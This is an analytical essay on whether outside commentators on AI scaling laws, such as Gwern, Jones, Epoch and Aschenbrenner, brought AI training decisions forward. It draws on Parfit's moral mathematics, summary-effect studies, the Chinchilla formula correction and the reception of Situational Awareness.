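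The difference between one essay and a hundred is an example of a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". Parfit begins with a point in the commentators' favour. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift, and four are ready to do so. If you join them, you might claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives. But they would have saved all hundred miners without you, and you could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Parfit concludes that you should count the difference your act makes, not your share of the total.

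The same reasoning applies to harm. If a hundred essays together brought a decision forward by four months, a critic can't just divide the time equally and hold each writer responsible for a little over a day. Some essays may have made no difference, perhaps because another writer would have published the same thing a week later. The moderator made this kind of argument in saying that another post would take the place of Jones's.

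Parfit then turns to cases where this way of counting seems to excuse everyone. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. This is overdetermination, in which the causes are more than enough to produce the effect, so no single one is necessary. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself.

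Many pieces of commentary could together cause a decision even though each writer can truthfully say that their own made no difference. Suppose the leaders of a search company will approve a large training run once they have seen the case for scaling in twenty places, and a hundred writers each publish an essay making it. Removing any one essay would not change the decision, but removing 81 would, because only 19 would remain.

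In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups and wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He thought it was enough to look at single acts, judged by what the person had reason to expect. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that firing would kill, and that is enough to condemn them both.

This revision suits commentary well because the hundred writers do not know that the number is twenty. If they think every number from 1 to 200 is equally likely, each essay has a 1 in 200 chance of tipping the decision. That is 0.5 per cent, the same as in the table, so with the table's other figures for the search company the expected harm is again 0.30 units. A writer who counts this small chance, instead of mistakenly rounding it down to zero, does not need to think about the group at all.

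Parfit's example was voting. In a close American presidential election, one vote might have a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result. But the result affects about two hundred million Americans, so the large number roughly cancels out the small chance. A scaling essay has far fewer people to persuade, but if getting very capable AI sooner is dangerous, it could affect many more people than an election does.

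Other cases have no tipping point. Suppose a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, and a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared among them. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice, but together the pints give every man a full pint. If a thousandth of a pint counted for nothing, nobody would have a reason to pour. Commentary is like this if each article makes executives slightly more comfortable with a very large training run and brings the decision slightly sooner. Parfit suggests that when an effect is spread thinly over many people, we should imagine all of it falling on one person. The expected harm of the essay in the table would then be a delay of nearly two days that one writer could have given the world but did not.

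In a variant of the story, the cart is already full when another person arrives, so there is no reason to add a pint that would only make it overflow. Likewise, if a company would have started the same project in the same month with only OpenAI's papers and GPT-3 to go on, the commentators' argument is correct, and even a hundred essays add nothing.

Parfit points out that the water already in the cart could have come from rain or from other people, and that this cannot affect whether I should add mine. Similarly, a writer deciding whether to publish needs to know how convinced the followers already are, regardless of whether essays or a product demonstration convinced them.

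A laboratory and its commentators also differ from Parfit's two gunmen. The gunmen act separately, so stopping one leaves the other, but an essay about Kaplan's paper would not exist if OpenAI had not published the paper. Parfit defines the group who together do harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Without the requirement that the group be the smallest, anyone could be added to it, and Parfit's example of an innocent extra member is Fred Astaire. Where the paper alone was enough to cause the harm, the laboratory is the whole group, and the essayists, like Astaire, are not part of it.

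A practical test is to imagine that all the outside commentary disappears while the papers, products and staff moves stay the same. If every follower still acts at the same time, the commentary did no harm, individually or collectively. If some follower acts later, the commentary as a whole did harm, and writers cannot excuse themselves by saying their own part was small. The test also deals with the shifting baseline in the July 2020 exchange, because it removes Jones's post, Gwern's comment and the moderator's promotion together.

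Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question. Parfit's original case against looking only at single acts rests mainly on intuitions about acts that overdetermine a harm, as Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, and the examples that prompt the strongest ones involve people who mean to do harm. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's view about groups and argues that intention separates wrong from permissible acts in such cases. On that view, Jones, who wrote to warn people, could have acted permissibly while a consultant who sold the same analysis to Google acted wrongly. But the two documents would bring a training run forward by the same amount if the same executives read them.

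The most forceful statement of the opposing view is *Just Pivot to AI*, written after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chatbot based on a successor to GPT-3, in late 2022. The essay argues that the scaling hypothesis had stayed a kind of secret even though the proof was public, because most people who could have acted on it did not believe it. It calls doing anything that might have convinced more people during that time "extremely risky" and very unethical. Its author had urged people not to work on AI at all, but decided that, with the secret out after ChatGPT, it was worth working on AI projects that might steer the technology in a good direction.

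In the formula's terms, the author believed that p was well above zero until ChatGPT appeared and close to zero afterwards. The author therefore accepts the commentators' argument, but only for the period after ChatGPT's release. But the author names no company that an outside writer had persuaded. The main example is Meta, which by this account took scaling seriously only after seeing ChatGPT. By then, Kaplan's paper had been out for nearly three years, and Jones's and Gwern's writing for more than two.

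## What outsiders add by putting findings together

Kaplan's paper did not lead Meta to act sooner, possibly because its results support a decision only when someone combines them with other facts.

In a well-known example from medicine, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed in 1986 that one group of papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a painful loss of circulation in the fingers, to thick blood, while another group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Swanson combined these published findings into a new suggestion, that the syndrome could be treated with fish oil. A small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

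Someone who puts findings together picks a few results out of thousands and connects them with facts from elsewhere. They may also explain the results to people who would never read the original papers, or draw a conclusion that the original researchers did not draw. This saves readers work, so the harm it can do depends on whether the followers had already done that work.

### Gwern's thesis and Jones's budget

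Kaplan and colleagues had measured the loss of language models. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern compared their curves and GPT-3 with results from images, games and robotics. For example, programs trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels but did worse on others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern concluded that the same simple methods become more stable and more general in many fields when developers make everything larger. OpenAI published measured curves for images, video and mathematics in October 2020. Gwern has revised the essay since, with one note dated October 2025, so its present text doesn't reliably show how much of this came before OpenAI's paper.

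Gwern also explained what a falling loss might mean. An untrained model needs eight bits to predict each character of text. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about five, and at about two the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, the improvements look tiny. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would save less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. People need about 0.7 bits, and Gwern argued that the last small gap between models and people contains most of what we call reasoning. The argument had long felt like a magic trick to Gwern, since closing the gap might take more text than exists or impossibly large models, but Gwern thought GPT-3 had made it believable.

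The essay contains a mistake that a specialist could have caught. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. But the first figure is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, and the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was only about a quarter, and even this compares losses on different test texts. Gwern expected a thousand times more compute to cut the loss by a further 30 per cent, which is slightly more than the corrected fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the mistake made Gwern's case look weaker than it was.

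On cost, Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 had taken only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero. Jones went much further in *Are we in an AI overhang?* and worked out what a company could afford. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, for a combined $120 billion, which Jones rounded down to $100 billion. For comparison, Jones cited Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market.

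Jones also estimated how far the price of training could fall. The $5 million figure for GPT-3 assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and perform 30 trillion operations a second. Spreading the price of a chip over a year of use gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A gaming card cost $1,000 and could in principle perform 125 trillion operations a second, which lowers that to about $25. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so its computation would cost about $3.6 million on the first chip and $91,000 on the gaming card. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks would stop anyone from reaching the lower figure, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

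None of this was in OpenAI's papers, and company accounts do not cover scaling laws. Jones connected the two and concluded that a project a hundred times larger would be a routine expense for a big technology firm. But Google's finance department knew the company's budget better than Jones did, and its engineers knew what its chips cost. The arithmetic was most informative to people who knew only half of it, such as a researcher who had never seen the capital budget or an investor who had never read Kaplan.

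### The shortage of text

Jones did not expect a shortage of text to limit scaling. A GPT-3 a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million or so books contain more words than that. DeepMind's 2022 results raised the requirement to about 32 trillion tokens for a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, based on the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

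In July 2022 *chinchilla's wild implications*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, applied DeepMind's published formula to well-known models and concluded that the amount of training text, and no longer their size, was limiting them. Nostalgebraist then went through developers' descriptions of their text collections to see how much more was available. DeepMind had already warned that future models would need far more text, and nostalgebraist added the claim that developers were running out of it.

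If a developer kept Gopher's 300 billion tokens of text and made the model infinitely large, the loss predicted by the formula would fall only from 1.99 to 1.94, the same loss that the much smaller Chinchilla achieves with more text. Chinchilla's training had already gone through DeepMind's main web collection about one and a quarter times.

This was the most practical of the outsiders' conclusions. An executive who accepted it would stop paying for models with 500 billion parameters and start buying, collecting or licensing text. A company's own specialists could have reached the same conclusion from DeepMind's formula with a calculator, but nostalgebraist made it available to people who would not have tried the calculation themselves.

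### Epoch's database

Developers describe their training runs in different ways. One paper gives parameters and tokens, another gives the number of chips and how many weeks they ran, and a third omits an essential detail. Epoch's founders collected these details for more than 100 models and converted them into a single unit, FLOP. When details were missing, they estimated, much as OpenAI had done for AlexNet.

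When Epoch's founders included the older and smaller systems, they found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months until the early 2010s and about every six months since. A follower who compared this with OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months would have concluded that the race was slower than OpenAI had made it look.

Unlike an essay, a database also has no thesis, and its users include people who want to regulate AI or forecast it. A company planning a very large training run could use it to compare its plan with those of its rivals, but it would care mainly about the five or ten largest current models, which one employee could look up in an afternoon. The other entries are useful mostly to people who study the whole field.

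### Correcting DeepMind

Outsiders can also find mistakes in a laboratory's work. DeepMind published the formula it had fitted to its training runs, but did not release the results of the runs themselves. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch recovered many of them from a chart. They converted the chart into a format that records the exact position and colour of every dot. The position gave each model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses, and fitted the formula again:

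L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This version fitted the recovered data much better. DeepMind's paper had also reported implausibly narrow margins of error. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, and that the resulting small numbers had made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding in the printed paper then made the fit worse.

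Before rounding, DeepMind's faulty formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. But DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20, in line with its other two methods. The corrected formula also gives about 20, so the correction removed the contradiction without changing the advice.

For the imaginary follower with 10²⁴ FLOP, the corrected formula gives about 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, almost the same as the rule of thumb. Using the printed formula, the follower would have trained a model less than half that size on more than twice the text. By the corrected formula, that model's loss would be only 0.3 per cent worse, but even so small an improvement takes a lot of compute at this scale, so the mistake would waste about a fifth of the follower's compute. However, the smaller model would be cheaper to run, so a company with many customers might have preferred it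 anyway.

A serious developer would also be unlikely to rely on someone else's formula for a large run. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a Google team that tested DeepMind's rule and again found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its own tests and found that the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu's team found that at 10²⁶ FLOP their data were consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so a follower working at that scale would still need its own experiments.

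After later work, a follower had even less to change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper did not match the dimensions listed beside them. By the standard way of counting parameters, all 50 sizes were off, by up to 15.2 per cent. They repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

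The correction mattered most to other outsiders. When Epoch announced *Chinchilla Scaling*, it listed work that had relied on the faulty fit, including Nostalgebraist's essay, a study of how to balance the compute used to train a model against the compute used to run it, a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama, and several of Epoch's own pieces. The shortage of text was real, but the printed formula had exaggerated it. With the corrected formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.95, slightly better than Chinchilla's 1.97. A larger model could therefore make up for missing text, but matching Chinchilla with 300 billion tokens would take about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times the compute.

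### Experiments on summaries

Nobody has run an experiment on essays about scaling, but researchers have measured the effect of summaries in other fields, and the best evidence comes from a randomised trial in chemistry. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) paid doctoral students $100 an article to write 43 encyclopedia entries on graduate-level topics that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015 they uploaded about half of the entries, chosen at random, and held back the rest for comparison.

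They then compared the wording of the articles with that of new papers in chemistry journals, before and after the upload. The journals' language moved slightly towards topics that had a Wikipedia article and slightly away from those that didn't. The difference was only 0.033 percentage points, on an average similarity of about 1.5 per cent, but it was spread over a huge number of papers. Thompson and Hanley estimated that each article had influenced about 250 papers to some extent. That figure is rough because they assumed that the whole effect fell on the 4 per cent of papers closest to the topic, and scaled up from one publisher to all of them.

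The effect was largest in the introductions of papers and less than half as large in the methods sections. Chemists seem to have used the articles more to explain where their work belonged than to decide what to do in the laboratory. The researchers could not be sure of this, because they looked only three to nine months ahead, and many of the experiments in those papers must have started earlier. A second trial, with 45 articles on econometrics, was too weak to show anything because those articles had less than a thirtieth as many readers.

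The effect of free Wikipedia summaries was strongest in the richest fifth of countries and absent in the poorest, where scientists are less able to afford journals. The researchers thought this was probably because people in poorer countries use Wikipedia less. A summary clearly influenced even scientists who had good access to the original papers, which weakens the argument that well-equipped readers have no use for one.

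A later trial tested judges, whose job is to consult the originals. In *User-generated content shapes judicial reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) randomised Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. The articles influenced which cases judges cited and how they wrote their own decisions. According to MIT News, the researchers suspect that judges and clerks with heavier workloads rely on Wikipedia more. If that is right, a small AI company with overworked researchers is more likely than Google to rely on an outsider's summary.

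Summaries also change which original papers people notice. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied 5.9 million journal articles published from 1990 to 2016 to see what happened to papers cited by the Annual Reviews journals, which publish surveys by invited experts. After its first such citation, a typical paper received about 11 per cent fewer citations in each later year than it otherwise would have, as researchers cited the review instead. About 30 per cent of papers gained citations.

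McMahan and McFarland also mapped which papers other researchers cited together in the seven years before and after each review. Before a review, a topic usually consisted of several tight clusters with few links between them. Afterwards, researchers focused on a few papers that connected the clusters. Some of this might have happened anyway, since experts tend to review a field when its clusters are already becoming connected. When McMahan and McFarland compared the reviews with similar articles published elsewhere, the estimated change in clustering fell to about a third of its original size.

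This resembles what Gwern did with scattered results on images, games and text. But the evidence applies only partly to AI developers. A chemist who borrows a framing from Wikipedia risks nothing, and thousands of chemists make such choices every month, so even a tiny average effect can be detected. Perhaps ten companies could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-3 in 2020, and each would have had to commit millions of dollars. The trials make it plausible that people at those companies read the essays and adopted their framing, but do not show that anyone changed a budget as a result. The weak effect on methods is a reason to doubt that anyone did.

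### Secrets made of public facts

Governments have long treated combining facts as a danger in itself. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, American officials can classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that would itself qualify for classification and that the separate facts do not reveal. For instance, a list of one base's fuel deliveries might be harmless, while a list of deliveries to every base could show where an army is about to move. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not apply to a blogger reading OpenAI's papers.

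In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had studied economics and had no security clearance. He had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which certain facts about nuclear weapons are secret no matter who works them out. It argued that the article contained ideas that had never been public, and that even the public parts became dangerous when someone explained them together.

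In March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. The complaint about essays on scaling is similar, since it also concerns a capable organisation acting sooner. In September a local newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the argument, and Morland's article appeared in November.

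The case supports both sides of the dispute about scaling. The government, which knew the real design, judged that an amateur had assembled something valuable from mostly open sources. But a second amateur did the same within months, so blocking one writer gained little time, and the trial showed the whole world that the secret could be worked out. The officials could also compare Morland's answer with the correct one, whereas in 2020 nobody could check Gwern's, and a follower who read it had to decide whether to believe it.

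### Whether rivals need the help

An obvious objection is that competent rivals do their own synthesis. A reader of Jones's post raised it in 2020, writing that Google and DeepMind "aren't stupid". GPT-2 had already caused a stir, and the reader wondered whether the two labs had privately trained huge models and kept quiet, as a company close to a breakthrough might. Gwern thought they had not.

The objection is very strong on technical matters. DeepMind, Google and DeepSeek all tested published advice with their own training runs, which no essayist could have done. Outsiders' work was usually later or rougher than what a large laboratory could produce internally, and some of it contained errors that a laboratory would have caught. A follower with its own training runs had little to learn from Gwern's loss figures or Epoch's corrected constants.

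A large company is less likely to have already drawn conclusions that cross departments. The people who understand loss curves rarely control the capital budget, and those who do control it don't read papers on the subject. Employees can therefore know every piece of Jones's argument between them without any one of them having put the pieces together, or having had a reason to. If Google lacked only conviction, as Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay could have helped someone inside the company make the case to their superiors, but only if those superiors were willing to take an argument from a blog seriously.

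## What outsiders add by making scaling respectable

An executive who would ignore an argument on a blog might act on it once a trusted source endorses it. The executive may already know about the scaling finding, perhaps through a specialist who has read Kaplan's paper, but doubt that it justifies a large training run. If a respected magazine, investor or former insider then endorses the finding, the executive might decide that it is more likely to be true, or at least safer to act on, and commit the money.

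Suppose a budget holder will approve a training run if they think scaling has at least a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and they currently put the chance at 40 per cent. A commentator then endorses scaling. The budget holder thinks this commentator is twice as likely to do so if scaling will succeed as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the odds double from 2:3 to 4:3, which is a chance of about 57 per cent, so the endorsement leads the budget holder to approve the run.

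The same endorsement moves a budget holder who starts at 10 per cent to only 18 per cent, and one who starts at 60 per cent had already approved the run. If the commentator praises every new technology, the endorsement is no evidence, and a budget holder who starts at 40 per cent stays there. If that budget holder spends an afternoon with GPT-3 and sees results that are ten times as likely if scaling will pay off than if it won't, the odds rise to 20:3, or 87 per cent, without the commentator. So outside commentary can change a belief enough to matter only if the budget holder is undecided, trusts the commentator and has no stronger evidence. If stronger evidence turns up two months later, the commentary has brought the decision forward by two months at most.

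An endorsement can also affect decisions without changing what anyone believes. A manager who loses $10 million on an idea looks less foolish if it came from *The Economist* than from a pseudonymous blog, because many others will have trusted the same source. If that protection lowers the chance of success the manager requires from 50 to 35 per cent, a manager who puts the chance at 40 per cent will now approve the training run. This effect depends more on whether the manager's superiors and shareholders trust the commentator than on whether the manager does.

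By Jones's arithmetic, a billion-dollar project with a potential trillion-dollar payoff was worth starting even at one chance in a thousand, so nobody should have needed an endorsement. Large companies still hesitated. Either they expected a much smaller payoff, or the people in charge of budgets wanted far better odds than their companies needed.

### Gwern's claim about conviction

Gwern claimed that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction and, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, tried to explain why. Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical and would build a very large model mainly if it expected to use it in something like Google Translate. DeepMind had secure funding from Google and thought its talent and private code made its piece-by-piece approach hard to copy, so it saw no need to hurry. Gwern also thought that Facebook's laboratory was uninterested, and that Chinese companies neglected other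 research because they could get money so easily for surveillance and online shopping.

OpenAI had no rich parent company and could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so Gwern thought it had little to regret if scaling failed. This suggests that OpenAI's bet on scaling had less to do with courage than with its position. It risked less than DeepMind, which had a successful research programme to lose, and an essay could not have changed that.

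The first reception of GPT-3 supports Gwern's view that belief in scaling was scarce. OpenAI released the paper in May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign, and Gwern wrote about it at length partly because it seemed to have sunk "almost without a trace". Within days, nostalgebraist (2020), the blogger who later wrote about the shortage of training text, called the paper disappointing and saw GPT-3 as just a bigger GPT-2. On many of the paper's tests, GPT-3's scores with a few worked examples had nearly stopped rising with model size and were still well below those of specially trained models. In practical work, nostalgebraist usually got better results by spending a few days preparing training examples for the exact problem.

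Nostalgebraist was more impressed by a small experiment that the paper hardly discussed. OpenAI's researchers gave the model the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence using it, and the model succeeded six times out of six. Several readers disagreed with the overall verdict. One replied that OpenAI had predicted larger models would become more general and had confirmed it.

Nostalgebraist agreed that larger transformers worked better, arguing that GPT-2 had shown this and "now everyone knows". The dispute was about how much the improvement was worth. A rival lab's researchers could likewise accept every curve in Kaplan's paper and still see no reason to spend $10 million. By 26 October, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper appeared, Gwern knew of no new model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which has 17 billion parameters, excluding designs that use only some of their parameters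 at a time. A count of published models misses any still in training, so it is only rough evidence of what rivals believed.

If Gwern was right, companies needed more than access to the findings and a strong incentive to make them act, so the argument that commentary adds little fails. But an essay may not have been able to supply the belief they lacked. Gwern described the rivals as too set in their ways to admit a mistake before it was too late, and thought that even GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. If GPT-3 itself could not persuade a company to act, an essay about it had little chance of doing so.

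Gwern was too pessimistic about GPT-3. In the essay, Gwern asked whether the model would start an arms race, and a note added in October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective Gwern first wrote in 2022, recalls "no fanfare and much scoffing" when the GPT-3 paper came out. Half a year later, people had spent months marvelling at what GPT-3 wrote for outside users, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along.

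Gwern also predicted in 2022 that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. According to a later note, this was the retrospective's most important mistake, because ChatGPT became a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the companies into giving the public access. Gwern credits two products, despite having more reason than almost anyone to notice the influence of essays on scaling.

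### The Economist and the White House

"The blessings of scale", the title of the magazine article that worried ofer in 2022, is also Gwern's name for the way many problems with neural networks disappear as the networks grow. The magazine may or may not have taken the phrase from Gwern, but the article put an idea from the fringe in front of readers who approve budgets. By then the largest companies had already made up their minds about scaling. An investor or a smaller company might still have been undecided, but ofer did not name one, and no executive appears to have credited the article with a decision.

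Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, gave a clearer account of how he came to believe in scaling. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he explained the background to the Biden administration's restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which were imposed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. He said the scaling laws of 2018 to 2020 had convinced him. He called Kaplan and colleagues' paper probably the strongest technical signal, and GPT-3 then added evidence that large investments would produce more capable models. "That was enough for me and others", he said, without mentioning any outside essay.

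Buchanan had been an outside commentator himself. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He recalled that several officials behind the controls had written about the subject in 2019 and 2020. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a *WIRED* report traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and in the White House science office. Their commentary reached policy because some of them took jobs in government.

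They then had to persuade their superiors. Buchanan said he arrived in 2021 with hypotheses he believed but could not prove, while the White House was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and later Ukraine. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, heard the group out and gave them "a lot of rope". This fits the conditions for legitimation well, since Sullivan had advisers he trusted and ChatGPT had not yet settled the question. But those advisers worked for him, and a blogger would not have had the same access.

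Chris McGuire, a member of the group, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that some colleagues were completely convinced that the scaling laws would hold. McGuire thought it a strong possibility but no guarantee. They all judged the controls worthwhile either way. Jones had expected companies to reason like this about a billion-dollar training run. The officials also found public arguments that did not depend on scaling, such as the use of the same chips in modelling nuclear weapons and in codebreaking, so an official who had never heard of Kaplan could support the policy.

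The controls were meant to slow followers in China. If earlier commentary helped bring them about, it may have delayed some companies' progress, and a fair estimate of its marginal harm would subtract that delay. The delay's size is uncertain. Sebastian Mallaby, who had originally supported the policy and interviewed McGuire in 2026, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and doubted that such a lead mattered much. McGuire expected the controls to have more effect as frontier models needed more chips, but conceded that Chinese companies could still legally train models on American cloud services.

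### The reception of *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner had credentials that Gwern lacked. He had worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. It extrapolated trends in AI progress to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most intellectual work, and then to systems far more capable than humans. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China, and predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

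Aschenbrenner wrote that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He was trying to convince everyone else. The laboratories had long been committed to scaling, so the undecided readers were investors, officials and people abroad. His material was mostly familiar to insiders. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called it a "useful, eye-opening synthesis" of conversations in Silicon Valley. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well.

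Investors responded most visibly, because Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund of the same name alongside the essay. By 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who became an adviser to the fund, told *Fortune* that he found Aschenbrenner's paper "provocative" and valued the insider's perspective behind it. Of the named decision makers, Duncan comes closest to crediting the essay for a decision, in his case to invest his own money in the fund.

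Shares in AI companies fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Fortune* also reported that a large technology fund kept its shares after an analyst there said, "Leopold says it's fine." This is almost a pure case of legitimation, because a trusted name replaced analysis. But the fund was deciding whether to sell shares, and its decision did not start a training run.

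The hedge fund made Aschenbrenner more believable to some people and less so to others. Sholto Douglas, a friend and a researcher at Anthropic, said Aschenbrenner was using the fund to become a credible voice in finance by putting his own money behind his forecasts. A spokesperson said almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund, a risk someone with serious doubts would be unlikely to take. But he also stood to gain if readers believed him, and several former colleagues saw the essay as a sales pitch.

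It is unclear how much the fund's money sped up AI. It went mainly into listed chip, infrastructure and power companies. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only indirectly, for example if a higher share price makes it easier to raise capital. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement nevertheless told *Fortune* that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". The fund later grew far larger and then collapsed, gaining 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 before falling from $45 billion to $10 billion in July, according to *The fall of AI’s shooting star* in *The Spectator*.

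The early backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Friedman was leading Meta's AI products and Gross was helping to run the team that builds its AI infrastructure. People close to Aschenbrenner, the essay's author, had therefore gained influence over one of the world's largest AI budgets. But Friedman had reportedly got to know Aschenbrenner through a blog post in 2023, a year before the essay, and neither he nor Gross appears to have credited the essay with any decision at Meta.

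Officials read Aschenbrenner's essay. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that "some general or national security person" would read it and conclude that it required action. In November 2024, Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that a congressional commission on relations with China had proposed a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. In a forum discussion titled *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one participant thought it "likely" that Aschenbrenner had influenced the proposal, but this was a guess. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave Reuters other reasons for the proposal, saying that China was racing towards AGI and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the balance of power.

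Others had been making the same case for years. *Transformer* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 national AI plan. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The 2024 proposal could easily have appeared without *Situational Awareness*.

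The next administration did not adopt Aschenbrenner's outlook. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump officials commonly believed in early 2025 that fears about AI's capabilities were greatly overstated. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 2026, the essay's forecasts about computing and electricity had held up much better than its political proposals, most of which remained unfulfilled or had been reversed. No official appears to have credited the essay with changing policy, and no executive appears to have credited it with changing a laboratory's spending.

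Chinese readers matter here because some of them work for follower laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. Thirteen of them, with a combined readership probably in the hundreds of thousands, covered *Situational Awareness*. A second wave of coverage came about a year after the essay's publication, when its author's hedge fund was reporting high returns, which had apparently given people a new reason to take the argument seriously.

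Only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was central to all four essays and the part most likely to provoke a rival. State media or a state-backed think tank took up every essay except Aschenbrenner's. The study suggests that technology commentators may influence policymakers and employees at Chinese AI companies, but it does not name anyone they persuaded. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, on one of the other three essays, found no clear sign that Beijing had "woken up" to a race for AGI.

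A chart may suit a busy budget holder better than a 165-page document. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one showing the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. It measured length by how long a skilled person needs for the task, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. An executive who can't interpret a loss of 1.94 can compare an hour of work with an engineer's wages. But METR tests models that companies have already built and that customers can often try, so even an investor who cites the chart may have been convinced by the product.

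### Commentary that lowers expectations

Outsiders also give budget holders respectable reasons to wait. Suppose a budget holder thinks scaling has a 60 per cent chance of paying off and requires at least 50 per cent to fund it. A trusted sceptic, who is twice as likely to object if scaling will fail as if it will pay off, then objects. The budget holder's estimate falls to 43 per cent, which is too low to fund the work.

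Sceptics have also written a lot about scaling. Garfinkel took OpenAI's compute trend to mean that progress had been very expensive and might slow. Ryan Carey in 2018, and Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser in 2022, argued that growth in training compute was becoming too costly to continue for long at the same pace. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their improved abstract reasoning. That forecast was badly wrong. *Situational Awareness* made a case for AGI by 2027. Two months later, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) told the national-security readers of *Lawfare* that this case rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

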